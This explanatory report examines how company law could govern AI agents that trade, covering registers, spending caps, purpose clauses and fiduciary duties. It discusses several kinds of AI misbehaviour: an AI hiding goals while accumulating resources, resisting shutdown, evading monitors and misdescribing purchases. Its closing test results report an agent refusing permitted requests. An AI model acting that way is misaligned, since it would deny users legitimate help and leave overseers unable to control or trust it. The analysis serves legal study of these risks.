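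An act is the company's if and only if it carries a valid signature, even if the copy that signed was working against the manager. This rule is harsh on the company, but it means a judge doesn't have to decide whether 40 copies were one AI agent or many. Each signature also leaves a record that an investigator can follow from the token back to the master key and the human owner.

In the reseller case, the register could have listed the copies as authorised to buy electronics only, so the first ticket seller's check would have shown that they were not authorised to buy tickets. Even if the copies had been free to buy tickets, a lifetime limit of $2,500 on each of the 40 would have kept the company's total debt within its $100,000.

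How well such limits work depends on who sets them. A seller could check a copy's limit but not how much of it the copy had already used, unless somebody kept a running total. More importantly, the AI manager issues the tokens, and it could issue 400 as easily as 40. An owner who wanted to limit the whole business would have to set the limit somewhere the manager couldn't change it, such as at the bank.

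Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to solve the problem of "thick" identity, which is deciding which AI agents the law should treat as one. Every AI agent needs money and computing power to achieve anything, and the A-corp would hold both. A manager would therefore share wide permissions only with copies that had the same goals. If it chose the wrong copies, they would waste the company's money and the company would fail. The surviving companies should behave as coherent actors, which a court could deter by threatening their assets.

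This is a prediction that relies on bankruptcies to weed out badly run companies, and each bankruptcy leaves behind creditors like the ticket sellers. It also relies on failure being expensive. If an owner could register a replacement for $100 the next morning, failure would cost them little. Arbel and colleagues think the cost of registering and funding each A-corp would discourage people from creating too many, but that depends on how much money the law requires, which they leave open.

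They would keep limited liability for owners, at least at first, because it would give people a reason to use the form. Owners would still lose their stake, and existing doctrines would hold those who behaved badly liable. If owners turned out to be escaping liability too easily, legislators could make veil piercing easier or abolish the limit.

They think the law should eventually make A-corps compulsory for AI agents that deal with the public. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose whom to deal with, and some businesses would rather not know whose AI agent is paying them. Businesses would therefore have to check AI agents' credentials, much as banks check their customers, and might share liability if they didn't. A lighter version of the requirement could start with finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

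### A holding company above the AI agent's company

Brensing, an independent researcher with the AGI Rights Project, proposes a structure that needs no new statute and consists of two ordinary European companies. An AI system runs the day-to-day business of the operating company, which can own assets and make contracts. A holding company owns the operating company, acts as its director, and can veto its decisions or shut it down. A human with fiduciary duties controls the holding company.

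The arrangement requires a jurisdiction that allows one company to be another's director, and Delaware does not allow this. Brensing suggests Cyprus or Malta, and a pilot in Cyprus is under development.

The operating company's founding document bars it from working on weapons or violating human rights, and requires it to publish quarterly reports and pay for an annual outside audit. The company keeps half of its net profits and spends the other half on research, legal initiatives and political advocacy, including for the possible recognition of artificial entities. That advocacy deserves some suspicion, because a structure meant to reassure people about AI-run companies would also fund a campaign to give AI more legal standing.

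Brensing describes the holding company as having the "ultimate legal liability". Under ordinary company law, though, a parent company is not liable for a subsidiary's debts just because it owns the subsidiary. The holding company would have to guarantee them. Even then, it is itself a limited company, so if it had only $20,000, the ticket sellers would recover about 13 cents on the dollar. Brensing relies on veil piercing to make the human being liable, so the sellers might have to persuade a court to disregard two companies instead of one.

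The veto is also slow. It would be useful against a plan to move into a new line of business, but would hardly help against 40 copies that together buy something every six seconds. The public would learn about the tickets from quarterly reports long after the money was spent. The design best suits an AI system that makes a few large decisions, which a person has time to read about beforehand.

### The case against personhood

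The oldest practical objection is that personhood would shield the humans involved. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that companies would use artificial persons to shift responsibility away from themselves. That year the European Parliament considered a status of "electronic persons" for advanced robots. The status was never created, which Brensing attributes mainly to worries about accountability and a lack of practical detail, though industry also opposed it.

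The objection is sound but limited, because the owner in the reseller case already avoids $800,000 of debt by using an LLC, a form that has been available for decades. A new form for AI agents would make this worse only if it were cheaper to set up, easier to hide behind or harder to pierce than an LLC. An A-corp with named owners would arguably be better than the LLCs that Delaware and Wyoming register now.

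The historian Yuval Noah Harari warns in *Nexus* (2024) that American law already makes it possible for an AI system to run a company, earn and invest money with no human in charge, and use that money to fund politicians. His warning applies to any legal form in which the human owner is absent or passive.

Simon Chesterman, a law professor, is less alarmed but also opposes legal personhood for AI for now. *From Slaves to Synths?* separates instrumental reasons for granting personhood, such as making it easier to hold somebody accountable, from inherent reasons based on moral worth. Chesterman finds neither kind sufficient for present AI and thinks existing law can deal with the gaps in the short term, though superintelligence might force lawyers to reconsider.

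One worry about power is that an AI agent might behave well for years while it accumulates resources, and then use them for goals of its own. Arbel and colleagues answer that agents with such goals would seek resources anyway, and that an A-corp would at least have them do so in the open, where a court can confiscate the money. They also argue that honest trade would become more attractive compared with going rogue, and that other A-corps would have an interest in stopping one that threatened the system they all profit from. If sellers of computing power had to check credentials, a copy that escaped without a company behind it would find it hard to buy the computing power it needs to run.

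The confiscation argument is persuasive for an AI agent that misbehaves early or on a small scale. It is weaker for the case people fear, in which an AI agent gives no cause for confiscation until it is too late. The hope that A-corps would check one another depends on their being independent. If a thousand of them run on copies of the same model, they may share a hidden goal. Arbel and colleagues seem aware of this, since elsewhere they suggest that voters might require developers to train models in different ways.

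The other worry is that A-corps would grow rich and leave humans with little say in the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that if AI takes over much of human work and there are no A-corps, the profits may well go to a handful of developers. Governments can tax A-corps and share out the proceeds. Humans would keep the vote, and could ban AI agents from critical sectors or let an A-corp grow only as it built up a good record.

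The comparison is fair, and taxing a company on a public register is easier than taxing an anonymous program. But the argument assumes that humans will keep control of politics even as they lose control of the money. In Harari's scenario, AIs use their money to buy political power. A legislature that adopted A-corps could bar them from political spending, and would presumably find that easier to do before they became rich.

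Some American states have passed laws against legal personhood for AI. Idaho barred it in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah forbade government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood in 2024. The Idaho and Utah statutes also deny personhood to animals and parts of nature, so their drafters probably had in mind cases such as New Zealand's Whanganui River, which became a legal person in 2017. Ohio legislators proposed a broader bill in 2025 that would also stop AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers.

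These bans are narrower than their wording suggests. They stop a judge or an agency from declaring that software is a person, but they don't stop an AI agent from running an LLC, because the LLC is the legal person and the software doesn't need to be one. Bayern's empty company would probably survive all three bans. A legislature that wanted to prevent such companies would do better to require every company to have a human owner and a human manager on record.

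### Which tools each form leaves available

The five tools of company law have different requirements. Veil piercing requires an owner, charter revocation requires a company, and fiduciary duties require somebody a court can hold responsible. Bayern's empty LLC has neither an owner nor such a person, so of these three tools only charter revocation can apply to it. An AI agent that is a person's tool has an owner but no company, which matters less because the owner is already fully liable. The table omits bans on AI personhood because they leave people free to use most of the other forms.

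| Form | Purpose clause | Fiduciary duties | Licensing | Veil piercing | Charter revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool of a person | None, only the owner's instructions | None that come from company law | The owner holds the licence | Unnecessary, as the owner is already liable | No charter to revoke |
| LLC with human owner and manager | Optional | Human manager | The company holds the licence | Possible | Possible |
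| LLC with no members | Only if the founder wrote one | Nobody a court can easily hold to them | Only if the regulator accepts an applicant with no human behind it | No owner to reach | Possible |
| Automated company in Argentina's draft | Optional | Human administrator | The company holds the licence | Possible | Possible |
| DAO in Argentina's draft | Compulsory | Human representative, with narrow liability | The company holds the licence | Possible in principle, against identified token holders | Possible |
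| A-corp | Permissions on the register could do the same work | Unclear for the AI manager | The company holds the licence, and its keys could carry the conditions | Possible, against named owners | Possible |
| Holding and operating company | Compulsory under the design | Human who controls the holding company | The operating company holds the licence | Possible, but through two companies | Possible, and the holding company can also shut it down |

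All five tools are available for an ordinary LLC with a human owner and manager, so a legislature doesn't have to create a new legal form to use them. The A-corp's new features are the public record of owners and the signed permissions, and a legislature could require both from ordinary companies that let AI agents trade for them.

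## Limiting what an AI agent may do: purpose clauses and the ultra vires doctrine

In the reseller case, the company's stated purpose is to resell household electronics, so all 600 ticket purchases fell outside it. An English court in the 1880s would probably have declared the purchases void and freed the company from paying any of the $900,000. An American court today would probably make it pay. Lawmakers abandoned the older rule because it hurt people who had done nothing wrong, and confining an AI agent to a stated purpose raises the same problem.

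### When a stated purpose could void a contract

Cox and Hazen, in *The Scope Of The Authorized Business And Duties To Other Constituencies*, distinguish a company's purpose from its powers. The purpose is the business the company exists to do, such as selling shoes. The powers are the methods it may use, such as signing contracts and borrowing money. Under common law, which is judge-made, a company had the powers its purpose clause listed and any others it needed to achieve its purpose. Anything beyond these was ultra vires and void, meaning neither side could enforce it.

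The leading English case is *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Co v Riche* (1875). A company registered for engineering work agreed to finance a railway in Belgium but then backed out, and Riche, the contractor, sued. The House of Lords, Britain's highest court at the time, ruled that the contract had been void from the start, even though the shareholders had tried to ratify it. Getzler explains in *Corporate Torts in England* that shareholders, and perhaps creditors, had dealt with the company relying on its founding document, and that letting it approve deals outside that document would have removed their protection.

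The owner of the reseller company could make the same complaint. Someone who puts $100,000 into reselling televisions has accepted the risk that they won't sell, but hasn't agreed to speculate on concerts.

English law was less strict with companies that the Crown had created by charter. Since a case in 1612, judges had presumed that such a company could do whatever a human being could. A contract that went beyond the charter was still valid, though the Crown could ask a court to cancel the charter. The stricter rule applied to companies created under an Act of Parliament, because Parliament could limit the powers of companies it created.

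### Why lawmakers gave it up

The rule protected shareholders but harmed those who had traded with the company. Founding documents were public and judges assumed that outsiders knew their contents, but a timber merchant was unlikely to look up a customer's purpose clause before each delivery. Merchants also couldn't learn one set of limits and apply it to every customer. As Getzler points out, every company might have a different constitution, so each could have a unique capacity to make contracts.

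Managers could also exploit the rule by making a deal outside the company's purpose and disowning it if it lost money. A carriage maker that speculated in copper, for example, could keep the profit without objection if the price rose, and use its purpose clause to escape the contract if the price fell. The contract was legally void for both sides, but the company was much more likely to know that.

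The doctrine was even harder to defend when somebody got hurt. Until the late nineteenth century, jurists took seriously the idea that a company couldn't be liable for a wrong its employees committed outside its powers. On that view, an injured passer-by had to sue the employees, who might have no money. The US Supreme Court rejected the idea in 1885. The English-trained jurist John Salmond still accepted it in 1907, but by 1913 he argued that the company was liable for its own failure to keep its employees within its powers. His later argument suits AI agents fairly well, because it treats a broken limit as a reason for liability instead of an excuse.

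Meanwhile, purpose clauses became less restrictive. A narrow clause put good business at risk, so founders had good reason to ask for a wide one, and judges increasingly read company powers broadly. Cox and Hazen describe how legislatures then let companies adopt "any lawful purpose". States that follow the revised Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state company law, don't require a statement of purpose.

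Legislatures also protected the contracts themselves. Under the Model Act, nobody may challenge a company's action for lack of power. Section 124 of Delaware's corporation statute has much the same effect. Britain began to cut the doctrine back in 1972 to comply with European rules meant to make contracts with companies secure across the common market. Under section 39 of its Companies Act 2006, nobody may now challenge the validity of a company's act because of a limit in the company's constitution. Canada's Supreme Court, in a 1991 judgment that Getzler quotes, called the old doctrine "a protection to no-one and a trap to the unwary".

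A company can still adopt a narrow purpose, but enforcing it is now mostly left to the company and its shareholders. Under section 124 and the Model Act, a shareholder can ask a court to forbid an unauthorised act, and the company can sue the directors or officers responsible for the loss. The state's attorney general can also go to court to stop the business. British law likewise lets a shareholder seek an injunction and requires directors to follow the company's constitution. None of this normally affects suppliers who already have a contract. Section 124 covers corporations but not LLCs, whose operating agreements can be stricter, so a lawyer for the reseller company would need to read the company's operating agreement first.

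### The councils that escaped their swaps

The old rule survived for British local councils, which at the time could do only what Parliament had expressly or impliedly authorised. The House of Lords' *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council and Others* (1991) shows how much damage the rule could still do.

The case concerned interest-rate swaps, contracts in which two parties pay each other interest at different rates on the same sum, which never changes hands. Suppose a council receives a fixed 10% on £10 million and pays the market rate. It gains £200,000 a year while the market rate is 8%, but loses £500,000 a year if the rate reaches 15%.

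Hammersmith bet heavily on falling interest rates. It had borrowed £390 million, but between December 1983 and February 1989 it entered into 592 swaps on notional sums of more than £6 billion. Rates then rose from about 8% to 15% in ten months. About 136 other councils had also used swaps, most of them cautiously, to steady interest payments on money they had actually borrowed. Some wanted cash up front, which a swap could provide while avoiding central government's controls, as the House of Lords described in *Westdeutsche Landesbank Girozentrale v. Islington London Borough Council* (1996). The banks had few worries because councils seemed "the perfect credit risk", in the words of Euromoney's *When even judges don’t understand the law*.

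The first court to consider Hammersmith's swaps voided all of them. The Court of Appeal thought purely speculative swaps were void, but that a council could use swaps to manage interest on its existing debt, or to limit the damage once it suspected its earlier swaps were unlawful. The House of Lords voided them all again. Lord Templeman, who gave the main judgment, held that something isn't incidental to a council's powers just because it is convenient or profitable.

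The banks bore most of the loss. They wrote off an estimated £600 million, and nobody has an accurate total for the legal costs of the 200 or more lawsuits that followed. They recovered some money because a court can order each side to return what it received under a void contract. Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Westdeutsche Landesbank Girozentrale v Islington London Borough Council* reports that the bank in that case had paid the council £2.5 million and received about £1.35 million, leaving a balance of about £1.15 million. Recovering that balance didn't give the bank its expected profit from the swap.

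Parliament had already protected lenders from this risk. According to a government answer in Hansard (1991), anyone lending money to a council had a right to repayment and didn't have to ask whether the council had the power to borrow. No such rule covered swaps, and Hansard records that by May the government had decided not to change the parties' obligations.

The doctrine worked as intended for Hammersmith's residents, because they didn't have to pay for a gamble that nobody had authorised. But the decision rewarded the most reckless council and barred careful ones from a useful market.

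In 1988 a newcomer to the swaps desk at Goldman Sachs noticed that Hammersmith council had an enormous number of contracts with the bank, all betting the same way, and telephoned the public body that oversaw council audits. The council took more than five years to make 592 contracts, which gave somebody time to notice. The copies in the reseller case make 600 in an hour, which leaves far less time for anyone to notice a problem.

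The doctrine has since weakened even for public bodies. The Localism Act 2011 gave English councils the powers that an individual generally has, and Local Government Lawyer suggests that these arguably include swaps. In June 2026 the High Court in London upheld €320 million of swaps between the city of Turin and the bank Dexia, as reported in One Essex Court's *High Court upholds derivatives and rejects Turin’s €150 million loss claim*. Turin had argued, among other things, that nobody had properly authorised them. Solicitors Journal's *dexia v torino lessons from the latest swaps ruling* explains that the court relied partly on the officials' apparent authority and on the city's two decades of performing the contracts and budgeting for them.

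### Voiding an AI agent's deals afterwards

A legislature could bring back ultra vires for companies run by AI agents, but the ticket sellers would then be worse off. They could take back their worthless tickets without being able to claim the price, so they would lose the full $900,000 and the owner would keep the $100,000. If the contracts stand, the sellers share that $100,000 and lose $800,000. Voiding the purchases therefore moves $100,000 from the people the AI agent harmed to the person who let it run without a total spending limit. The banks in the swaps cases could at least recover cash, but the sellers would get almost nothing even if a court ordered the company to pay for what it had received, because the tickets are worthless.

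Companies would also go back to disowning losing deals. Suppose half the tickets doubled in value and the other half became worthless. If every contract stood, the company would pay $900,000 and resell the good tickets for $900,000, breaking even. If it could quietly keep the good half and have the other contracts declared void, it would pay $450,000 for tickets worth $900,000. Proving that anyone had planned this would be hard, since nobody can reliably establish why the AI agent bought the tickets.

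### Enforcing the deal and penalising those inside

Under the modern approach, the sellers keep their contracts, and the company or its shareholders act against whoever broke the limit. This works reasonably well when directors spend months considering a new line of business, because a shareholder who hears about the plan can go to court before anyone signs. In the reseller case, the company is insolvent in under seven minutes, so there is no time for an injunction.

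Any penalty would also have to fall on a person. According to Desai and Riedl, a human legal agent who exceeds his or her authority may become personally liable for the deal, lose pay or face punitive damages. Computer science's standard model of a software agent has no equivalent penalties, and they argue that software doesn't understand financial or criminal liability as a human does. Whether a human director or manager must answer for the AI agent's conduct depends on fiduciary duties.

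The reseller company is also unlikely to sue the person who set up the AI agent, because that person is its only owner. If the company becomes insolvent, someone acting for the creditors might bring the claim. The purpose clause would then be useful evidence, because the owner had written down that the business was electronics yet gave the AI agent the means to buy anything. Salmond's argument about failing to keep servants within their powers would fit this case. The claim might eventually get the sellers some of their money if the owner has money, but it wouldn't stop the agent from making any of the purchases.

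### Blocking the deal beforehand

The third possibility is to make the purchase fail if it is outside the limit. Arbel and colleagues would do this through the national register of A-corps. They compare it with how a bank now handles a loan request from an LLC. The bank looks the company up in a state register and contacts its managers to confirm who may act for it, which can involve notarised documents or a meeting. With an AI agent, the other side's software would instead check the agent's signature and registered permissions.

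The permissions can restrict several things at once. In one example, an AI agent may trade in one class of asset but not another, commit the company to at most $10,000, and operate only in a particular market and until a certain date. A request that breaks any of these conditions fails, just as a card payment fails when it exceeds the cardholder's limit.

For the reseller company, an entry might allow purchases of household electronics, up to $5,000 each, from American sellers, until the end of the year. All 600 ticket orders meet the limits on price, place and date but fail the one on asset class, because tickets are not household electronics.

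This largely answers the nineteenth-century complaint that nobody reads purpose clauses. Companies could all have different limits, as they did in Victorian England, and sellers wouldn't have to study them. Web browsers already do a similar check whenever they connect securely to a site. Arbel and colleagues expect each check to take between a tenth and a third of a second. The copies order something every six seconds on average, so even the slowest check would finish long before the next order.

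It works only if sellers check. The company can pay for only 66 ticket purchases, so it still becomes insolvent if more than 11% of the 600 sales go through without a check. In practice the margin would be smaller, because an AI agent that one seller turned away could try others until it found one who didn't check. Ticket agencies also make their money by selling tickets, so they might not adopt a system that mainly rejects customers unless the law made them bear the loss when they skipped it.

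Desai and Riedl think that many of the necessary controls already exist in the chain of APIs (program interfaces) that an online purchase passes through. They imagine a historian who asks an AI agent to acquire any references to an obscure theory but forgets to set a maximum price. The AI agent finds a rare book that rival pricing programs have bid up to $24 million, and orders it. The card company declines the payment because it exceeds the historian's credit limit. If a smaller mistake had gone through, an alert for large transactions might have caught it, or the historian could have disputed the charge.

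The example is persuasive for a single absurd purchase. The ticket orders would be harder to catch because each was for an ordinary amount, and a credit limit restricts only how much a customer spends, not what the customer buys. More importantly, the ticket sellers gave credit themselves, so no card company was involved. Desai and Riedl also expect shops and banks to stop dealing with any provider whose AI agents cause too many disputed payments. That gives providers a good reason to be careful over months, but it doesn't help sellers who have only an hour.

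A simpler way to use interfaces is to leave some of them out. A language model can't operate an outside program unless somebody connects it and supplies instructions for using it. The old distinction between corporate purposes and powers has a parallel here. An owner can restrict an AI agent's powers by giving it no means of buying on credit. Restricting its purpose is harder, because a payment program that lets it buy a television also lets it buy a ticket. Even the restriction on credit fails if the agent has a general-purpose web browser, which it could use to fill in a seller's credit application.

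### The arithmetic of spending caps

Many owners will try a spending cap first, because they can set one without defining their business. How well a cap works depends on which deals it counts together. The owner's existing $5,000 limit applies to each deal separately, so it stops none of the 600 orders and would have allowed them to cost as much as $3 million in total.

A $100,000 cap on the whole company would stop the 67th purchase. The first 66 cost $99,000, and another would bring the total to $100,500. All the sellers would be paid in full, but the owner would be left with worthless tickets and $1,000. This kind of cap protects creditors very well but hardly protects the owner.

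If the software applied the same $100,000 cap to each copy separately, each could make 66 purchases, and the 40 copies together could spend $3.96 million. In the reseller case each copy spends only $22,500, so all 600 purchases would go through. The owner could instead divide the $100,000 equally among the copies, giving each $2,500. Each could then buy only one ticket order, for a total of $60,000. But no copy could buy a $3,000 batch of televisions, which is the company's real business.

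The table shows the result of each rule, assuming that the copies try to make all 600 purchases and that every check works.

| Rule | Purchases made | Sellers' loss | Owner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void the deals afterwards | 600 | $900,000 | None |
| Enforce the deals, with no recovery from insiders | 600 | $800,000 | $100,000 |
| $5,000 limit on each deal | 600 | $800,000 | $100,000 |
| $100,000 cap for each copy | 600 | $800,000 | $100,000 |
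| $2,500 cap for each copy | 40 | None | $60,000 |
| Shared $100,000 cap | 66 | None | $99,000 |
| Asset-class check | 0 | None | None |

A shared cap needs one running total, and the system must record each purchase before approving the next. After 65 purchases the company has spent $97,500, which leaves room for one more. If all 40 copies ask at the same instant and the system approves them before recording any, the total reaches $157,500. Card companies avoid this by reserving the money when they approve a payment. Sellers who give credit would need a common register that did the same for debts.

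To protect the owner too, a cap must be set according to how often someone checks the account. If the owner checks every evening, a shared cap of $10,000 a day would let through six ticket orders totaling $9,000 before anyone noticed. It would also hold up a legitimate $12,000 order of televisions until the owner approved it. That seems acceptable for a small business, though a large wholesaler might find it intolerable.

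### Why an A-corp could not plead ultra vires

An ordinary company can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted outside the scope of their job. Arbel and colleagues would not let an A-corp argue this about its AI agents, because the law recognises no separate person inside an A-corp who could have exceeded their powers.

They use "ultra vires" in a slightly different sense from the *Ashbury* case, where the company itself lacked the power to make the contract. The practical danger is the same in both, because a company could deploy an AI agent, wait to see what happened and then disown the results. Their rule prevents this for any order that carries a valid signature and falls within the registered permissions.

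It is less clear what should happen to a ticket seller who skips the check and accepts an order outside those permissions. In the A-corp design, an act without valid credentials is not the company's act, so this seller might end up much like Riche. That result would be easier to defend than it was in 1875, because the seller could have avoided the loss with a check that takes a fraction of a second. But it would again let the company keep good deals and drop bad ones, at least with careless sellers. A legislature could prevent this by letting only the seller decide whether to enforce such a deal, but sellers would then have less reason to check. The best compromise is probably to void the deal only if the company returns everything it received and gives up any profit from similar purchases, although tracing that profit through hundreds of transactions would be tedious.

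None of this should affect people who never agreed to deal with the AI agent. If a company registers an AI agent to manage a warehouse and the agent sends a van into someone's house, the homeowner had no reason to check the agent's permissions beforehand. The company should pay because, as the US Supreme Court reasoned in 1885, companies have to answer for acts done in their name even when those acts go beyond their powers.

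### What a program can and cannot check

An asset-class check, such as a rule against buying tickets, still works well when an AI agent is copied, because the rule applies to every copy, however many there are. This assumes the agent can't edit its own permissions. The agent's opacity is also much less of a problem, since the check depends on what the agent buys rather than why.

Someone still has to describe the goods. If the AI agent does this, it could describe a concert ticket as audio equipment, by mistake or deliberately, and a seller who knows better may not correct it for fear of losing the sale. An electronics shop's gift card would pass as a purchase from an electronics shop, but the AI agent could perhaps exchange it for something else. The register should take the description from the seller, and the seller should be liable if it is false.

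Vague purposes are a more serious obstacle. "Household electronics" clearly covers a television and excludes a concert ticket, but the company also needs cardboard boxes, insurance and perhaps a hired van. A judge would allow these as incidental to the business, whereas a program needs a list of permitted purchases, and whoever writes it will leave something out. If the owner adds a general category for business expenses, the AI agent might classify the tickets under it as client entertainment.

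Under the Court of Appeal's approach in the swaps litigation, the same contract could be lawful if the council wanted to steady its interest payments and void if it wanted to speculate. A register can't apply that rule, because the answer depends on the reason for the contract, and an AI agent's own account of its reasons is poor evidence. The House of Lords' rule, that councils could not enter into swaps at all, would be easy to program, but it also stopped dozens of careful councils from doing something sensible. Limits that software can enforce will tend to be this blunt, so owners will have to accept that they block some good deals.

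Many owners won't accept a narrow purpose for their agents unless they have to. Companies moved to "any lawful purpose" because narrow clauses lost them business, and an owner filling in a register would be similarly tempted to tick every asset class and market. Sellers could respond by demanding cash from any AI agent with unlimited permissions, which would at least give companies some benefit from adopting a narrow purpose. In markets where a bad trade can hurt people far beyond the two parties, regulators may prefer to set trading limits themselves.

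## Fiduciary duties: who must answer for an AI agent's conduct

Spending caps and asset-class checks stop only the mistakes somebody foresaw. In the reseller case, the owner limited the size of each deal but forgot to limit the total. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Kolt quotes, describes this as a very common failure in AI. The system finds the best way to reach its stated goal, and something the user cared about but forgot to mention ends up at an extreme.

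Human managers pose much the same problem as AI agents, because nobody can list every way to misuse a company's money. Fiduciary duties require managers to act in the company's interests generally, so the list of specific prohibitions can be shorter. For this to work with an AI agent, somebody has to owe the duty and have something to lose by breaching it. That could be the AI agent itself, the company that built or deployed it, or the people who run the business.

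### Loyalty, care, obedience and oversight

The duty of loyalty forbids a fiduciary from exploiting the position for personal gain. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) imagine a principal who sends a buyer to get 100 widgets for $10,000. The buyer finds them for $9,000, bills the principal for $10,000 and keeps the difference. This is a breach even though the principal was willing to pay $10,000. Loyalty also bars a fiduciary from helping the other side of the deal, competing with the principal or exploiting the principal's confidential information.

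The duty of care requires a fiduciary to be attentive and to find out what matters before deciding. Courts enforce it lightly against directors. The business judgment rule protects directors who act in good faith, with reasonable care and in the company's best interests (Helleringer and Möslein, 2025, *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*). Directors who study an investment properly are therefore usually not liable, even if the company loses everything it invested. In Delaware, a claim for lack of care requires gross negligence, and a corporation's charter can excuse directors from paying damages even then.

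The duty of obedience covers only the principal's lawful instructions. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that, under agency law, an agent who commits a wrong on the principal's orders is still personally liable for it.

Oversight is mainly a duty of directors, who delegate most of the work. They must make a good-faith effort to learn whether the company is breaking the law.

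These duties protect the principal or the company. Suppliers such as the ticket sellers can't normally sue a customer's directors for running its business carelessly.

### Making the AI agent the fiduciary

In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, the law professor Robert Rhee (2026) considers whether an AI could hold a manager's job in its own right. Rhee calls this a "nonstarter" unless the AI can fulfil a manager's fiduciary duty, because nothing should run a firm if the law can't hold it to account. But Rhee thinks there may be a way to meet this condition. The AI would have to be a legal person, and the owners would write fiduciary duties into its contract, keep certain decisions for themselves, monitor it and reserve the power to remove it. The risk of being sued by outsiders would give the owners a reason to keep monitoring.

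An earlier article, Rhee's *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (2025), would allow AI managers only in private firms that are not corporations, such as LLCs and partnerships. The law already lets a legal person manage an LLC but not a corporation. Corporations also tend to be larger, so a bad AI director could do more damage. A 2024 draft of the article adds further conditions, including federal registration and rules for removing AI managers. Rhee's proposal is for a future AI with self-awareness and general intelligence, not today's shopping software.

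Rhee's line between corporations and LLCs is awkward for creditors because it would allow AI managers in LLCs, where fiduciary duties protect outsiders least. In Delaware, an LLC's owners can waive those duties almost entirely, and creditors can do less about a breach than they could with a corporation.

*Artificial Fiduciaries* (Li, 2024) also proposes fiduciary duties for AI systems capable of human-like decisions, including AI board members and robotic financial advisers. AI directors are attractive partly because companies have struggled to find truly independent human ones. An AI director would have no friendship with the chief executive, but its developer might sell software to the company whose board it sits on.

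A more basic difficulty is that a court normally orders a disloyal fiduciary to pay, and an AI agent has nothing to pay with. *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), therefore rejects duties on the software as unenforceable. Somebody could give an AI agent its own money, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that an AI program that cares about its own resources has a conflict of interest whenever it works for someone else, and that fiduciary law exists to control such conflicts.

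### Incentives, monitoring and penalties

Principals have traditionally controlled human agents by rewarding, monitoring and punishing them. Kolt argues that these methods all work less well on AI agents.

A sales commission works because the salesperson wants the money. An AI agent pursues whatever its training and instructions direct it towards, which may not include money. Incentives may also address the wrong problem. A chief executive who wastes shareholders' money on a private jet knows what the shareholders want but prefers something else. When an AI agent goes wrong, it is often because it can't handle the situation, and a bonus wouldn't help. The many failed shopping trips in Visa's test fit this explanation, though Kolt also notes limited but growing evidence that some AI agents pursue their own interests.

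Even human agents are hard to monitor, since people often hire experts for work they can't do or judge themselves. The speed, scale and unpredictable behaviour of AI agents make monitoring harder. Kolt quotes law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on the oddity of asking humans to check systems designed to outperform humans. Other AI agents could monitor them instead, but may fail in the same ways. If this monitoring led people to trust AI agents more, a failure could also do more damage.

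If a human agent breaches a duty, the principal can dismiss them, claim damages or tell others in the trade. An AI agent doesn't by default value money, freedom or its reputation. A developer could train it to value its freedom, but then it would have a reason to resist being switched off. Arbel and colleagues are more optimistic about enforcement because they expect AI agents to avoid penalties that get in the way of their goals.

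Kolt's argument is strong against relying on duties that fall on the software, but much weaker against duties on people, because the owner of the reseller company does care about money. The point about monitoring also depends on what needs watching. A simple program can enforce a total spending cap. Judging whether the company should buy a particular television at a given price is much harder to automate, and owners most want a loyal and careful manager for that kind of decision.

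### Designing AI agents to follow the law

If penalties don't reliably motivate an AI agent, its developer can try to design it to obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require this, at least where the stakes are high, and especially in government. Their "law-following AI" would be loyal to its principal but refuse to break the law for them. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when the expected penalty for its principal outweighs the gain.

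O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties on AI agents without making them legal persons. The law already protects some beings that owe few or no duties, such as small children, so in principle it could also impose duties on entities it does not protect. Hernandez Delgado (2025), who critically evaluates the proposal in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks to Spanish law for an existing parallel. O'Keefe and colleagues use the example of a knife to answer the objection that an AI agent is only a tool. After a stabbing we blame the person who held the knife, but if a knife could recognise an attempted murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

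Many legal duties depend on a mental state such as intent, which an AI agent may not have. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that intention, as the law uses it, consists largely of a plan or disposition to do what furthers a goal and avoid what frustrates it. Someone who doubts that an AI agent has feelings can still accept that it has plans. They also think courts could adopt whichever way of attributing mental states best protects the public, without first deciding what an AI agent's mind is like.

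Company law offers a precedent for building obedience to the law into AI agents. States grant charters only for lawful purposes, courts can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law, and directors must watch for violations. O'Keefe and colleagues would likewise require developers and users to make sure that their AI agents follow the law. This requirement is the most practical part of the proposal, because it gives courts somebody to hold responsible. The AI agent's own duty to obey the law would then mainly supply the standard for judging its conduct.

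Requiring the AI agent to follow the law would do little in the reseller case, since buying concert tickets is legal. That might change after the 67th purchase, when the company owes more than it has. A human buyer who knew this and kept ordering on credit might be committing fraud, so a law-following AI agent should stop. But no copy runs up more than $22,500 of debt, so unless the copies share a running total, each could reasonably conclude that the company can pay. A legal rule that depends on knowledge is hard to apply when that knowledge is split among 40 copies.

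### How AI agents behave in tests

Developers already instruct their models to respect the law. Whether the models do so and stay loyal to their users is partly an empirical question, but there is little evidence from commercial settings.

The most direct test is Greenwood's *Loyal Agent Evals* (2026), which a Stanford project commissioned. Greenwood wrote a contract setting out duties of loyalty, care, obedience and disclosure, and a permissions file that included a $200 limit per transaction and a list of approved sellers. A model received instructions based on both and responded to 47 written scenarios, 40 about consumers and seven about businesses. Automated rules checked for particular behaviour, such as asking for confirmation before a purchase. A second model judged whether each response as a whole matched what a good fiduciary would do.

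The model passed 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business scenarios. In one business scenario, a customer asked for a refund on day 31. Company policy allowed refunds for 30 days but state law required 60, and the model followed state law. In each of the seven consumer scenarios it failed, the model refused to do something it was allowed to do. For instance, it declined to estimate the price of a 2018 Honda Civic and to recommend a restaurant because it treated limits on purchases as limits on everything.

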